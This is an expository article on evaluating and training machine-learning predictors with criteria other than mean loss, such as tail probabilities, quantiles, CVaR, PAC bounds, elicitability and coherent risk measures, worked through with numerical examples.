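# Judging learned predictors by tails, thresholds and other measures instead of average loss

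## What does the usual measure of performance average, and what can replace the average?

In machine learning and statistics, a predictor is a rule that uses the known facts about a case to guess an unknown one, such as how many units a shop will sell next week or whether an email is spam. A learning algorithm builds such a rule from past cases, called the training data. Researchers estimate how well the rule will work on new cases by running it on test data, which are cases that weren't used to build it. They nearly always report the result as an average. An average doesn't show how errors are spread across cases, and sometimes the spread matters more. For example, a shop can survive many small forecasting errors but go bankrupt after one large one. For such purposes, statisticians, economists and machine learning researchers have developed other summaries, including quantiles, averages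 over only the worst cases, and the probability of crossing a limit.

### Loss, expected risk and regret

A loss is a number that says how bad one prediction was on one case. For a sales forecast it might be the squared difference between forecast and sales. For a yes/no classifier the simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Write h for the predictor, Z for a randomly chosen new case and ℓ(h; Z) for the loss. The expected risk of h is the average loss over the distribution that new cases come from:

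R(h) = E[ℓ(h; Z)].

Nobody knows that distribution, so nobody can compute R(h) exactly. The standard approach is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the predictor from a class of candidates with the lowest average loss on the n training cases, (1/n) Σ ℓ(h; Zᵢ). If the training cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the new ones, the training average is a reasonable estimate of R(h). Holland and Tanabe (2021) call this set-up the classical paradigm in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, a survey of the alternatives.

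Regret is how much worse a predictor or algorithm scores than the best one available. When the score is expected risk, regret is called excess risk, R(ĥ) − min R(h), where ĥ is the learned predictor and the minimum is over the comparison class. If a spam filter errs on 11% of emails and the best filter in its class errs on 8%, its excess risk is 0.03. If every predictor in the class is bad, excess risk can be zero while expected risk is high. In bandit problems, where an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only the payoff of its pick, researchers add up the regret over all rounds.

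### Two draws, two averages

A learned predictor's loss depends on two random draws. The test draw determines the case the predictor is tested on. The training draw determines the data the algorithm receives, and therefore the predictor it produces. For an algorithm that collects data as it runs, such as a bandit algorithm, the training draw is the whole run.

Expected risk averages over the test draw alone, for a predictor that no longer changes. But ĥ depends on the training data, so R(ĥ) is itself a random number, high after an unlucky sample and low after a lucky one. Judging the algorithm takes a second average, over training draws. (ERM's average over the training cases is something else again. It runs over the cases inside one training set, as an estimate of the average over the test draw.)

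The word "risk" can be confusing because it refers to two different averages. In the short lecture note *Risk vs Risk*, Kakade points out that statisticians use it for the average over training sets, which evaluates a procedure, while machine learning researchers use it for the average over test cases, which evaluates a single predictor. Kakade would prefer that machine learning dropped its usage.

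*How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) shows why both draws matter with the example of a retailer who sets the order for a product from last year's sales. After a slow year the order is too low, and a week of normal demand empties the shelves because the draw of training data was unlucky.

### What can replace an average

A criterion is any rule that turns a distribution of losses or regrets into one number for comparison. The mean is one criterion. These are the main replacements, with L for the random loss or regret:

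- The probability of exceeding a tolerance t, P(L > t). A tolerance is a limit on loss or regret, and anything above it counts as failure, however far above.
- The quantile at level β, the smallest value u for which P(L ≤ u) is at least β. In finance its name is value at risk.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases.
- A metric computed from a whole set of predictions. F1, a score for yes/no classifiers, equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct yeses, FP wrong yeses and FN missed ones. It is not an average of per-case losses, because the effect of one more correct yes depends on all the other predictions. The gap between the best attainable value of such a metric and the value a classifier reaches is its metric regret.
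- A transformed regret. Squaring the regret of each run before averaging over runs, for instance, gives large regrets more weight.

A tolerance is a limit on losses, whereas a decision threshold is part of a classifier, the predicted probability above which it answers yes.

In a finite sample, CVaR is the mean of the largest losses. As α, the fraction of cases in the tail, rises to 1, CVaR becomes the expected risk, and as α falls to 0, it becomes the worst case (*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, 2026). If several cases tie at the edge of the worst fraction, only as many of them count as it takes to fill that fraction. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) labels CVaR by the size of the tail, as here, while Besbes and Rieger use the complement, so their CVaR at 0.99 covers the worst hundredth of cases. A second formula for CVaR,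 from the optimization researchers Rockafellar and Uryasev, makes it practical to minimize.

### Two predictors, several verdicts

Suppose predictor A has losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 12 on ten equally likely test cases. Predictor B has a loss of 2.2 on every case.

| Criterion | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.2 | A |
| Chance of a loss above 2.1 | 0.2 | 1 | A |
| Quantile at 0.8 | 2 | 2.2 | A |
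| Quantile at 0.9 | 3 | 2.2 | B |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 7.5 | 2.2 | B |
| Chance of a loss above 5 | 0.1 | 0 | B |

The CVaR of A is the mean of its two worst losses, 3 and 12. The distributions in the table are known exactly, so the disagreement comes entirely from different definitions of good performance, not from estimation error or small samples.

Changing the tolerance from 2.1 to 5 reverses which predictor is better, and so does changing the quantile from 0.8 to 0.9. The instruction "minimize the chance of failure" is therefore incomplete until someone sets the tolerance. The ranking by CVaR is steadier in this example. It favors B unless the average covers more than about the worst 91% of cases.

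The criteria also differ in how they respond to the size of a disaster. If A's largest loss rises from 12 to 1,200, the mean rises to 120.8 and the CVaR at 0.2 to 601.5, while the quantile at 0.9 stays at 3 and the chance of exceeding 5 stays at 0.1. Someone who has to bear the loss will probably want to use the mean or the CVaR.

The same ten numbers can also represent the excess risks, in percentage points, that algorithm A reaches on ten equally likely training sets. Algorithm B always has an excess risk of 2.2 points. We now grade each learned predictor by its ordinary average over test cases and replace only the average over training draws. A is better on average, but one time in ten it produces a predictor with an excess risk of 12 points. The quantile of excess risk over training draws is called quantile risk. At confidence 1 − δ, it is the excess risk that an algorithm stays within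 on all but a fraction δ of training draws. At confidence 0.9, it is 3 points for A and 2.2 for B. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) argues for such quantiles in sequential problems, where two algorithms can have similar expected loss and very different tails.

### Replacing both averages at once

Averaging losses over test cases for each training set, and then over training sets, gives the same answer as pooling all the losses and averaging once. If CVaR replaces the mean, the two methods can give different answers, as Besbes and Rieger show with a two-action example.

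Suppose action 0 always has loss 1, while action 1 has loss 0 with probability 3/4 and loss 2 with probability 1/4. The criterion is CVaR at level 0.5, the average loss over the worst half of cases. For action 1, that half consists of the quarter of cases with loss 2 and another quarter with loss 0, so its CVaR is 1, the same as for action 0, and both actions are optimal. Now suppose an algorithm chooses action 0 if action 1 would have had loss 2 on the first training observation, and action 1 otherwise. Its choice is optimal for every training set, and its average CVaR over training sets is 1.

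If the losses are pooled over both draws, however, a loss of 2 has probability 3/16, a loss of 1 has 4/16 and a loss of 0 has 9/16. The worst half of this distribution averages 5/4. Besbes and Rieger call the additional 1/4 the sample-risk premium. It appears even though no decision was bad, because the pooled calculation uses one cutoff between the worst half and the rest for both actions, while the separate calculations use a cutoff for each action. The means show no such gap. Action 0 has a mean loss of 1 and action 1 has a mean loss of 1/2, and weighting these by 1/4 and 3/4 gives 5/8, which is the pooled mean.

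The pooled distribution is relevant to a retailer who fits orders for thousands of products and adds up the losses across all of them, while a manager with one product and the training data already in hand faces only the test draw. In the numerical examples that Besbes and Rieger computed for ERM (called sample average approximation in their field), the premium made up roughly 74% to 97% of the pooled regret. Those examples cover two particular settings, and the share will vary elsewhere.

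### From an average to a probability

Markov's inequality connects the mean to the chance of a large value. For any random quantity X that is never negative and any a > 0,

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a.

The bound holds because outcomes with X ≥ a contribute at least a · P(X ≥ a) to the mean, and the remaining outcomes cannot lower it, since none is negative. For predictor A and a = 5, the bound is 2.0/5 = 0.4, while the true probability is 0.1. The bound is often at least this loose, but no tighter one holds without further assumptions, because a variable that equals either 0 or a meets it exactly.

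Excess risk X is never negative when the algorithm picks from the comparison class, so by Markov's inequality it is at most E[X]/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. If the average excess risk is 0.01, the excess risk is at most 0.2 on at least 95% of training draws. At 99% the bound rises to 1, which is uninformative for the zero-one loss because its excess risk never exceeds 1. *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (Ma, Verchand and Samworth, 2024) uses the inequality in the other direction, from quantiles to averages, for minimax comparisons, which concern the best achievable worst-case performance over a stated class of problems.

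### The probably-approximately-correct guarantee

Learning theory's best-known guarantee already replaces one of the two averages. An algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with enough training data,

P{ R(ĥ) ≤ min R(h) + ε } ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the training draw. The tolerance ε on excess risk is the "approximately", and the confidence 1 − δ is the "probably". With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 training sets in 100 lead to a classifier within two percentage points of the best in the class. In other words, the quantile risk at confidence 0.95 is at most 0.02.

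The computer scientist David Haussler recast this as a decision problem. As Holland and Tanabe present his model, each training draw gets a value of 0 or 1 depending on whether the excess risk stayed within ε, and the learner tries to minimize the average of that value. Holland and Tanabe print 1 for success, but 1 has to mean failure because the learner is minimizing. The average over training draws is then the failure probability, and the PAC condition requires it to be at most δ. Haussler used the word regret for the 0-or-1 value itself, whereas Kakade and many others use it for the gap in expected risk.

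The condition does not limit how far a failure exceeds ε. Kakade calls high-probability statements essentially stronger than statements about the average. This is right when the bound holds for every δ, because integrating over δ then gives a bound on the average. A bound at a single δ does not limit the excess risk on the remaining draws. With the zero-one loss, excess risk cannot exceed 1, so the average is still bounded, and in the example above it is below 0.07. With an unbounded loss, the average could be arbitrarily large.

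Inside the PAC condition, R is still an average over test cases. Holland and Tanabe generalize that part. Let C be any criterion applied to the distribution of test losses, and let 𝒞 be a set of acceptable values. The requirement becomes

P{ C(ĥ) ∈ 𝒞 } ≥ 1 − δ.

If C is the mean and 𝒞 contains every value up to min R(h) + ε, the requirement is the PAC condition. If C is CVaR, the requirement is that the tail loss stay within a limit on most training draws. The acceptable set 𝒞 can also be a band around a target, which rules out values that are too low as well as too high, or it can be defined by relative closeness to the target, as Haussler did.

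The form is broad, but it excludes some measures. It always accounts for the random draw of training data through a probability of success, so it leaves out expected excess risk and the pooled CVaR of Besbes and Rieger. It covers F1 only if the loss records which kind of error occurred, because zero-one loss does not distinguish false positives from false negatives.

### Where expected loss came from

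Holland and Tanabe trace the mean back to letters by the Bernoullis and Gabriel Cramer in the early eighteenth century, and a problem with it has been known for nearly as long. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2ᴷ ducats if that takes K tosses. Each possible K adds 2ᴷ · (1/2ᴷ) = 1 to the expected payout, so the expected payout is infinite, yet it seems foolish to pay a large sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of the payout, which kept the average but changed the quantity being averaged.

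Von Neumann and Morgenstern later gave probably the strongest argument for the mean. Anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy their axioms must rank those gambles by the average of some utility function. But a squared error that a programmer chose for convenience is rarely anyone's utility, and the axioms support averaging a loss only if it already measures how bad each outcome is.

Abraham Wald brought the idea into statistics from 1939 on, treating inference as a decision with a loss and calling the expected loss "risk". Machine learning came to use the mean through classification, where a zero-one loss takes only two values, so its mean, the probability of error, describes its whole distribution. In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis worked out when error rates on training data come close to the true ones across a whole class of classifiers. Vapnik then extended the problem to losses of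 any kind, and Valiant's PAC model of 1984 made the pair ε and δ familiar to computer scientists. Losses became more general over these decades, but researchers and textbooks kept summarizing them by the mean.

Holland and Tanabe say the mean remains in use because it is intuitive, convenient to analyze and easy to implement. It is convenient to analyze because, for any predictor chosen in advance, the training losses are independent and their average is an unbiased estimate of the expected risk. A criterion that weights losses by rank, as CVaR does, loses this convenience because the weight on each training loss depends on all the others.

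## How does the criterion change the best prediction when the probabilities are known?

Suppose a workshop will need Y spare parts next week, and a forecaster knows that Y is 0 with probability 0.45, 2 with probability 0.30 and 10 with probability 0.25. There is nothing to learn from training data, so the only randomness is in the test draw. The forecaster has to predict Y with a single number x, and the best x depends on what the workshop wants to minimize.

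| Quantity to minimize | Best x |
|---|---|
| Average squared error | 3.1 |
| Average absolute error | 2 |
| Average pinball loss at level 0.9 | 10 |
| Largest possible absolute error | 5 |
| Chance of missing by more than 0.5 | anything from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Chance of missing by more than 1 | 1 |

The average of (x − Y)² has slope 2(x − E[Y]), so it is lowest at the mean, 0.30 · 2 + 0.25 · 10 = 3.1. Raising x by a tiny step increases the absolute error by that step if Y is at or below x and reduces it by that step if Y is above x, so the slope of the average absolute error is P(Y ≤ x) − P(Y > x). This slope is −0.10 between 0 and 2 and +0.50 between 2 and 10, so the average absolute error is lowest at 2, the median.

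The pinball loss charges different prices for the two directions of error. At level β, each unit of shortfall costs β and each unit of excess costs 1 − β. The slope is now P(Y ≤ x) − β. With β = 0.9 it is still −0.15 between 2 and 10 and turns positive only above 10, so the best forecast is 10, the quantile at 0.9. (Unequal costs do something similar to a yes/no classifier, where they move the decision threshold.)

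The largest possible error is the greater of x and 10 − x, which is lowest at 5. The probabilities don't affect this, so 5 would still be best if the chance of needing ten parts were one in a million. If Y has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, the largest possible error is infinite for every x, and the criterion is meaningless, as Holland and Tanabe note.

As the tail shrinks from all cases to only the worst, CVaR of the absolute error goes from the average error to the worst-case error. The best forecast is 2 if the tail covers more than 90% of cases, 1 if it covers between 50% and 90%, and 5 if it covers less than half. It drops to 1 before rising to 5 because a forecast of 2 is off by 2 whenever Y is 0, which happens 45% of the time, while a forecast of 1 is off by only 1 when Y is 0 or 2.

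### Scoring by a tolerance

A forecast x is within c of the outcome exactly when Y falls between x − c and x + c. The best forecast is therefore the midpoint of the interval of width 2c that contains the most probability, a general result given by Gneiting (2009) in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. With a tolerance of 0.5, the interval can contain only one of the three outcomes, so it should contain 0, the most likely one. With a tolerance of 1, it can contain both 0 and 2, which raises the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.75, but only if x is exactly 1.

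The size of a miss has no effect on this choice, as with any probability of crossing a limit. A forecast of 1 is off by 9 a quarter of the time, and its average squared error is 21, compared with 16.6 for the mean.

The best forecast can also jump after a small change in the tolerance. The forecast x = 1 is uniquely best at a tolerance of 1, but it never succeeds at 0.99, because the window around it then runs from 0.01 to 1.99 and contains no possible outcome. Continuous distributions can produce jumps too. Suppose 40% of the probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 60% evenly between 10 and 13. With a tolerance of 0.9, a window can cover all 40% in the lower block but at most 36% in the upper block, so the best forecast is around 0.5. With a tolerance of 1.1, a window in the upper block can cover 44%, so the best forecast moves to around 11.5.

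Tolerances can still be appropriate. Gneiting cites a proposal by Henderson, Jones and Stare to count a survival forecast as accurate if the patient lives between half and twice the predicted time, so a forecast of two months is right for a death between one and four months. If the people who use the forecast treat everything in that range alike, they should want the forecast whose range, which has a fixed width on a logarithmic scale, is most likely to contain the actual survival time.

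### Scores that don't match the question

Gneiting simulated a volatile daily asset price to show how misleading a mismatch between forecast and criterion can be. A statistician who knew the process forecast the true mean each day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest squared error (5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist). But the pessimist had narrowly the lowest absolute error and by far the lowest absolute percentage error, which divides the error by the outcome. The optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides the error by the forecast.

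The statistician had the best information but gave a forecast that suited only one of the four scores. A forecaster with the same information who tailored the number to each score won or tied every time. Absolute percentage error favors forecasts well below the mean or median, yet 44% to 52% of respondents used it in three of the four business surveys Gneiting collected. Gneiting recommends either announcing the score in advance or asking for a named summary, such as the mean, and using a score that fits it.

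### Which summaries have a matching score?

That advice works only if a suitable loss function exists. Statisticians call a summary of a distribution elicitable if some loss function has its lowest average at that summary and nowhere else, for every distribution in a stated class. Under mild conditions, the mean and the quantiles are elicitable. A summary may have many such losses. For the mean, for example, any loss of the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x) works if φ is strictly convex, where x is the prediction and y is the outcome. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error.

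Some summaries of a distribution are not elicitable, meaning that no loss function makes them the best forecast. Kent Osband showed in 1985 that if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable summary, any mixture of them must have that value too. The average loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the average losses under the two distributions, so a forecast that minimizes both also minimizes the loss under the mixture. Variance is not elicitable, because an outcome that is always 0 and an outcome that is always 1 both have variance 0, but a fair coin toss between them has variance 1/4.

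CVaR fails as well. Gneiting's proof uses pairs of distributions like this one, with CVaR taken over the worst half of cases and large values counted as bad:

- F₁ is 0 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and 10 with probability 1/4. Its CVaR is (2 + 10)/2 = 6.
- F₂ is 4 or 6 with equal probability. Its CVaR is also 6.
- An equal mixture of F₁ and F₂ has a worst half made up of 10 (probability 1/8), 6 (1/4) and 4 (1/8). Its CVaR is 6.5.

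Suppose two teams forecast the CVaR of a bank's loss every day, and a manager ranks them by averaging some score of each forecast against the loss that followed. Whatever score the manager picks, for some loss distributions a wrong number will do at least as well on average as the true CVaR. More days of data won't help, because the fault is in the score. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013), a paper on risk measures, warns that a score that does not fit its target can produce "grossly misguided conclusions" about forecasters, and lists CVaR as its most striking case of a target with no fitting score.

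The limit applies to forecasts of CVaR's value. We can still compare two predictors by the CVaR of their own losses, as with predictors A and B earlier.

### Forecasting CVaR together with a quantile

A forecaster who reports the quantile as well as the CVaR can be scored after all. The formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev helps to explain why. For a random loss L and a tail fraction α,

CVaR = min over q of { q + E[max(L − q, 0)]/α },

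and the minimizing q is the quantile at 1 − α. So the quantile is the place where a certain average loss is lowest, and CVaR is how low it gets. Variance is related to the mean in the same way, as the lowest average squared error, and *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) uses this parallel to show that both pairs are jointly elicitable.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved the result for the quantile and CVaR and described the whole family of scores that work, assuming finite means and unique quantiles. One member of the family, rewritten for losses, scores a quantile forecast q and a CVaR forecast c by

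S = e⁻ᶜ · (q + max(L − q, 0)/α − c − 1).

Because e⁻ᶜ is positive, the best q is the true quantile for every c. With that q, the average score is e⁻ᶜ · (CVaR − c − 1). Its slope in c is e⁻ᶜ · (c − CVaR), which is negative when c is below the true CVaR and positive when it is above, so the best c is the true CVaR.

The manager can now rank the two teams, but only on their joint forecasts. A team with a perfect CVaR and a poor quantile can lose to a team that is slightly wrong about both. Fissler and Ziegel show that the joint score cannot be a sum of separate scores for the quantile and the CVaR. Sums do work when each summary is elicitable by itself, as with several quantiles, and *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) builds its joint scores as such sums.

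Another way around the problem is to minimize an error that isn't an average over cases. *The Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization, Statistical Estimation, and Machine Learning* (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2025) describes a regression method that estimates CVaR directly in this way. Its error depends on the whole distribution of residuals, through their CVaRs at every level, so it can't be broken down into a score for each case.

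### Coherent risk measures

A summary can be easy to score and still be a poor guide to risk. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have. Written for losses, with ρ as the measure, they are:

- Monotonicity: if L₁ is never larger than L₂, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂).
- Translation: adding a certain loss k adds k to the risk, ρ(L + k) = ρ(L) + k.
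- Positive homogeneity: scaling the loss scales the risk, ρ(λL) = λρ(L) for λ > 0.
- Subadditivity: combining risks does not increase the total, ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂).

Quantiles satisfy all of these except subadditivity. For example, suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise lose nothing. The 0.95 quantile of each loan's loss is 0, because each has a 96% chance of no loss. The chance that neither loses money is only 92.16%, so the 0.95 quantile of the combined loss is 100, which is more than the sum of the two separate quantiles.

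CVaR over the worst 5% satisfies the rule. For one loan, that 5% consists of the 4% of cases with a loss of 100 and 1% with no loss, so the CVaR is 80, and the two loans' CVaRs add up to 160. For the pair, a loss of 200 has probability 0.16%, and losses of 100 make up the remaining 4.84%. The pair's CVaR is therefore 103.2, which is less than 160.

Subadditivity here depends on how the bank handles losses tied at the quantile. If it instead averaged every loss at or above the quantile, each loan would score 4, because its quantile is 0 and every case counts. The pair would score about 102, far more than the loans' total of 8, so subadditivity would fail. *On the coherence of expected shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) compares several such definitions and identifies one that is coherent for any loss distribution.

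### Do the axioms bind in machine learning?

Artzner and colleagues were thinking of financial positions, and I would not expect every axiom to carry over to predictors.

Subadditivity requires that the risk of a combined loss be no greater than the sum of the separate risks. A bank adds up the losses on its loans, but someone choosing between two classifiers will deploy only one and never add their losses. The rule is disputable even for banks, because a merged bank can fail from losses that would have bankrupted only one of two separate firms. For a model builder, the main benefit is computational. Subadditivity and homogeneity together make a criterion convex, and applying a convex, monotone criterion to a convex loss gives a convex training problem, which standard optimizers handle well.

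Homogeneity is easier to give up. Holland and Tanabe's survey includes the tilted risk, (1/γ) log E[e^(γL)], which weights large losses exponentially when γ is positive. With γ = 1 and a loss that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the tilted risk is 0.62. Doubling the loss more than doubles the risk, to 1.43. That is reasonable for anyone who finds a loss of 2 more than twice as bad as a loss of 1. Grechuk and colleagues report that people in finance also had many different reasons to drop this axiom.

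Monotonicity is a much more reasonable requirement. Researchers have analyzed learning with the mean plus the standard deviation of the loss, which violates it. A predictor that always has a loss of 1 scores 1. A predictor that has a loss of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest scores 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, so the criterion ranks the first predictor as better even though its loss is never lower and sometimes higher.

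Some criteria are designed to violate the axioms. If a tenth of the labels in a data set are wrong, many of the largest losses will come from those labels, and CVaR will concentrate on the cases that should get the least weight. Holland and Tanabe describe an inverted CVaR that averages the smallest losses and ignores the largest. It is not subadditive, but it may well be better for such data. Fissler and Ziegel report a related dispute in finance, where some authors prefer quantiles to CVaR because they are more robust, and others doubt that the usual statistical notion of robustness suits risk measurement.

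Coherence also tends to conflict with elicitability. CVaR is one of the spectral risk measures, a family of coherent measures in which only the mean is elicitable by itself. Expectiles avoid this conflict. They minimize an average squared error with different weights for forecasts that are too low and too high. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the best forecast for the workshop is 7.7 parts. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* finds that, of the quantile, CVaR and the expectile, only the expectile is both coherent and elicitable. The paper still rates CVaR's properties as the most satisfying of the three, because a forecaster can report the quantile alongside it.

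## How is a model trained to reduce its worst losses?

To minimize CVaR, a training algorithm has to reduce the largest losses, but every change to the model can change which losses are the largest. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula solves this by adding one number, a cut-off between the largest losses and the rest, which the optimizer adjusts along with the model.

### The cut-off formula

By the formula in the previous section, the CVaR of a random loss L at level α is the lowest value, over all cut-offs q, of

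G(q) = q + E[max(L − q, 0)]/α.

To see why, suppose q rises by a tiny step. The first term rises by the same step. Each loss above q now exceeds it by one step less, so the second term falls by P(L > q)/α steps. The slope of G is 1 − P(L > q)/α, which is negative while more than a fraction α of losses lie above q and positive once fewer do. G is therefore smallest when exactly a fraction α lies above q. At that point, the second term is the average amount by which the tail losses exceed q, and adding q gives the average tail loss.

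Predictor A from the first section had losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 12. With ten cases and α = 0.2, the second term is half the sum of the excesses.

| Cut-off q | Sum of excesses above q | G(q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 11 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 |

The lowest value is 7.5, the average of 3 and 12, and every cut-off from 2 to 3 gives it. The formula also works when the tail includes only part of a case. With α = 0.25 the tail holds two and a half cases, and q = 2 gives 2 + 11/2.5 = 6.4, which is the tail average (12 + 3 + ½ · 2)/2.5.

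A badly chosen cut-off can only make G higher than the CVaR, so an optimizer that lowers G is lowering an upper bound on the CVaR even before it finds the right cut-off.

### Training the model and the cut-off together

Write θ for the parameters of the model and ℓᵢ(θ) for its loss on training case i. Tail training minimizes

q + (1/(αn)) Σ max(ℓᵢ(θ) − q, 0)

over θ and q at once. If each loss is convex in θ, this objective is convex in θ and q jointly, as Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, point out. The standard way to minimize it on large data sets is stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model from one small random sample of training cases (a mini-batch) at a time:

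1. Draw a mini-batch and compute the loss of each case under the current model.
2. For each case with a loss above q, compute the gradient, which is the direction in parameter space that raises that loss fastest, and divide it by α. Give every other case a gradient of zero.
3. Average the gradients over the whole mini-batch and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.
4. Compute the share p of cases above q, and change q by a small step times p/α − 1.

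The last update corrects a cut-off that has too many or too few cases above it. When the mini-batch is A's ten losses and α is 0.2, a q of 1.5 has three cases above it, so q rises by half a step. A q of 5 has only one, so q falls by half a step.

A model trained to reduce its worst losses can be much worse on average. In the workshop example from the previous section, forecasting 2 parts gives the lowest average absolute error, and forecasting 5 parts gives the lowest CVaR at 0.2. Switching from 2 to 5 cuts the CVaR from 8 to 5 but raises the average error from 2.9 to 4.4.

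### Noise and bias from mini-batches

Suppose α is 0.01, the cut-off is already right and each mini-batch has 64 cases. About 53% of mini-batches then contain no case above the cut-off and leave the model unchanged. In the others, one or two cases supply the whole update, with gradients multiplied by 100. Curi and colleagues report that these methods usually caused numerical overflow at the learning rates that suited ordinary training. On an image-classification task, the basic algorithm never passed 70% training accuracy, while average-loss training reached 85% in nine passes over the data. More generally, *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) reports that the variance of the gradient typically grows as the tail gets thinner, so methods that control the variance need ever larger samples.

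A common shortcut is to drop the running cut-off and average the worst fraction α of each mini-batch. This is steadier, but on average it understates the CVaR. For example, if α = 0.2 and a mini-batch has five cases drawn at random, with replacement, from A's ten losses, the mini-batch CVaR is the largest of the five losses. This averages 6.18, although the true CVaR is 7.5. With ten draws the average is 6.79. The bias arises because the shortcut fits a new cut-off to every mini-batch, choosing the one that minimizes G on that mini-batch. The result is therefore never higher than the value of G at the true cut-off, which averages to the true CVaR.

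Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved that for losses between 0 and B this bias is at most of order B/√(αn), where n is the size of the mini-batch. When they trained linear models on images of digits and on the ImageNet photo collection, the bias was negligible even with ten cases per mini-batch. To correct the bias, their algorithm occasionally draws a much larger mini-batch, subtracts the average gradient of its two halves from the gradient of the whole, and adds the difference to its gradient estimate, scaled up to make up for how rarely it does this. On average this reproduces the gradient of a very large mini-batch with little more computation than a small one needs. In the experiments, though, the extra noise made the corrected method perform worse than plain mini-batches with a well-tuned size and learning rate.

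The corrected algorithm has the best guarantee. For convex losses, it needs about 1/(αε²) gradient computations to get within ε of the lowest CVaR, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee for the joint updates of θ and q is about 1/(α²ε²), and average-loss training needs about 1/ε². At α = 0.01, the corrected algorithm therefore needs about 100 times as many gradient computations as average-loss training, and the joint updates need up to 10,000 times as many.

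Curi and colleagues use a sampler that draws high-loss cases more often as training proceeds. It starts with equal weights on all training cases and, after each draw, raises the drawn case's weight by an amount that grows with its loss. A cap keeps any case from becoming more than 1/α times as likely as under uniform sampling. The model takes an ordinary gradient step on the sampled cases, without dividing by α, so training begins as average-loss training and gradually concentrates on hard cases. On the image task above, this method reached 85% training accuracy in seven passes.

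*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) offers another remedy, replacing the all-or-nothing cut-off with the smooth weight 1/(1 + exp(−s(ℓ/q − 1))), where s sets the sharpness. With q = 2 and s = 2, a loss of 12 gets a weight of 1.00, a loss of 3 gets 0.73, 2 gets 0.50, 1 gets 0.27 and 0 gets 0.12. A large s approximates the hard cut-off, and a very small s makes the weights nearly equal, as in average-loss training.

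When the tail contains very few cases, an algorithm can also fit a probability distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold, and train on that distribution instead of the observed extremes. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) tried this for the CVaR of the worst thousandth of cases, on data where extremes were not especially prominent. Over four training runs, the method differed clearly from training on the observed extremes at first, but the two had similar validation CVaR after about 20 of the 50 passes.

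### CVaR as a worst-case average

Each training case gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1/(αn), and the weights add up to 1. The CVaR is the highest weighted average loss that such weights can produce. For predictor A with α = 0.2, no weight can exceed ½, so the average is highest with half the weight on the loss of 12 and half on the loss of 3.

The proof takes only a few lines. For any allowed weights and any cut-off q,

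Σ wᵢℓᵢ = q + Σ wᵢ(ℓᵢ − q) ≤ q + (1/(αn)) Σ max(ℓᵢ − q, 0).

The equality holds because the weights add up to 1. The inequality holds because dropping the negative terms and raising the remaining weights to the cap cannot lower the sum. So no weighted average exceeds G(q), whatever the cut-off. Setting the weights of the worst αn cases to the cap gives the CVaR, which is the lowest value of G, so the highest weighted average equals that lowest value.

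Distributionally robust optimization chooses the model that minimizes the highest average loss over a set of distributions. Minimizing CVaR is a special case, in which the set contains every distribution that makes no kind of example more than 1/α times as common as it is in the original distribution.

Tail training can therefore be useful even when rare disasters aren't the concern. Suppose a minority makes up a fifth of the population and nobody recorded who belongs to it. Its average loss can't exceed the CVaR at 0.2, the average loss over the worst fifth of cases, so lowering the CVaR lowers the upper bound on the group's average loss. *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to train on CVaR. But reweighting can't represent a kind of case that is absent from the data, and the worst fifth of cases may not correspond to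 any real group, in which case the model gives up average performance for protection that nobody needs. Curi and colleagues concede that the worst-case distribution might be too pessimistic to occur in practice.

### Other ways to weight the cases

CVaR is one of many training criteria that reweight the cases. Changing the limit on the weights gives another form of distributionally robust optimization. For example, the χ² limit requires the average of (nwᵢ − 1)²/2 to stay below a constant, which allows large weights on a few cases as long as most stay near 1/n.

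The tilted risk from the previous section, with its parameter γ, needs no explicit limit. In its gradient, case i has a weight proportional to e^(γℓᵢ). In *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) use positive γ to help badly served groups and negative γ to reduce the influence of outliers, and treat the criterion as a smooth approximation to CVaR.

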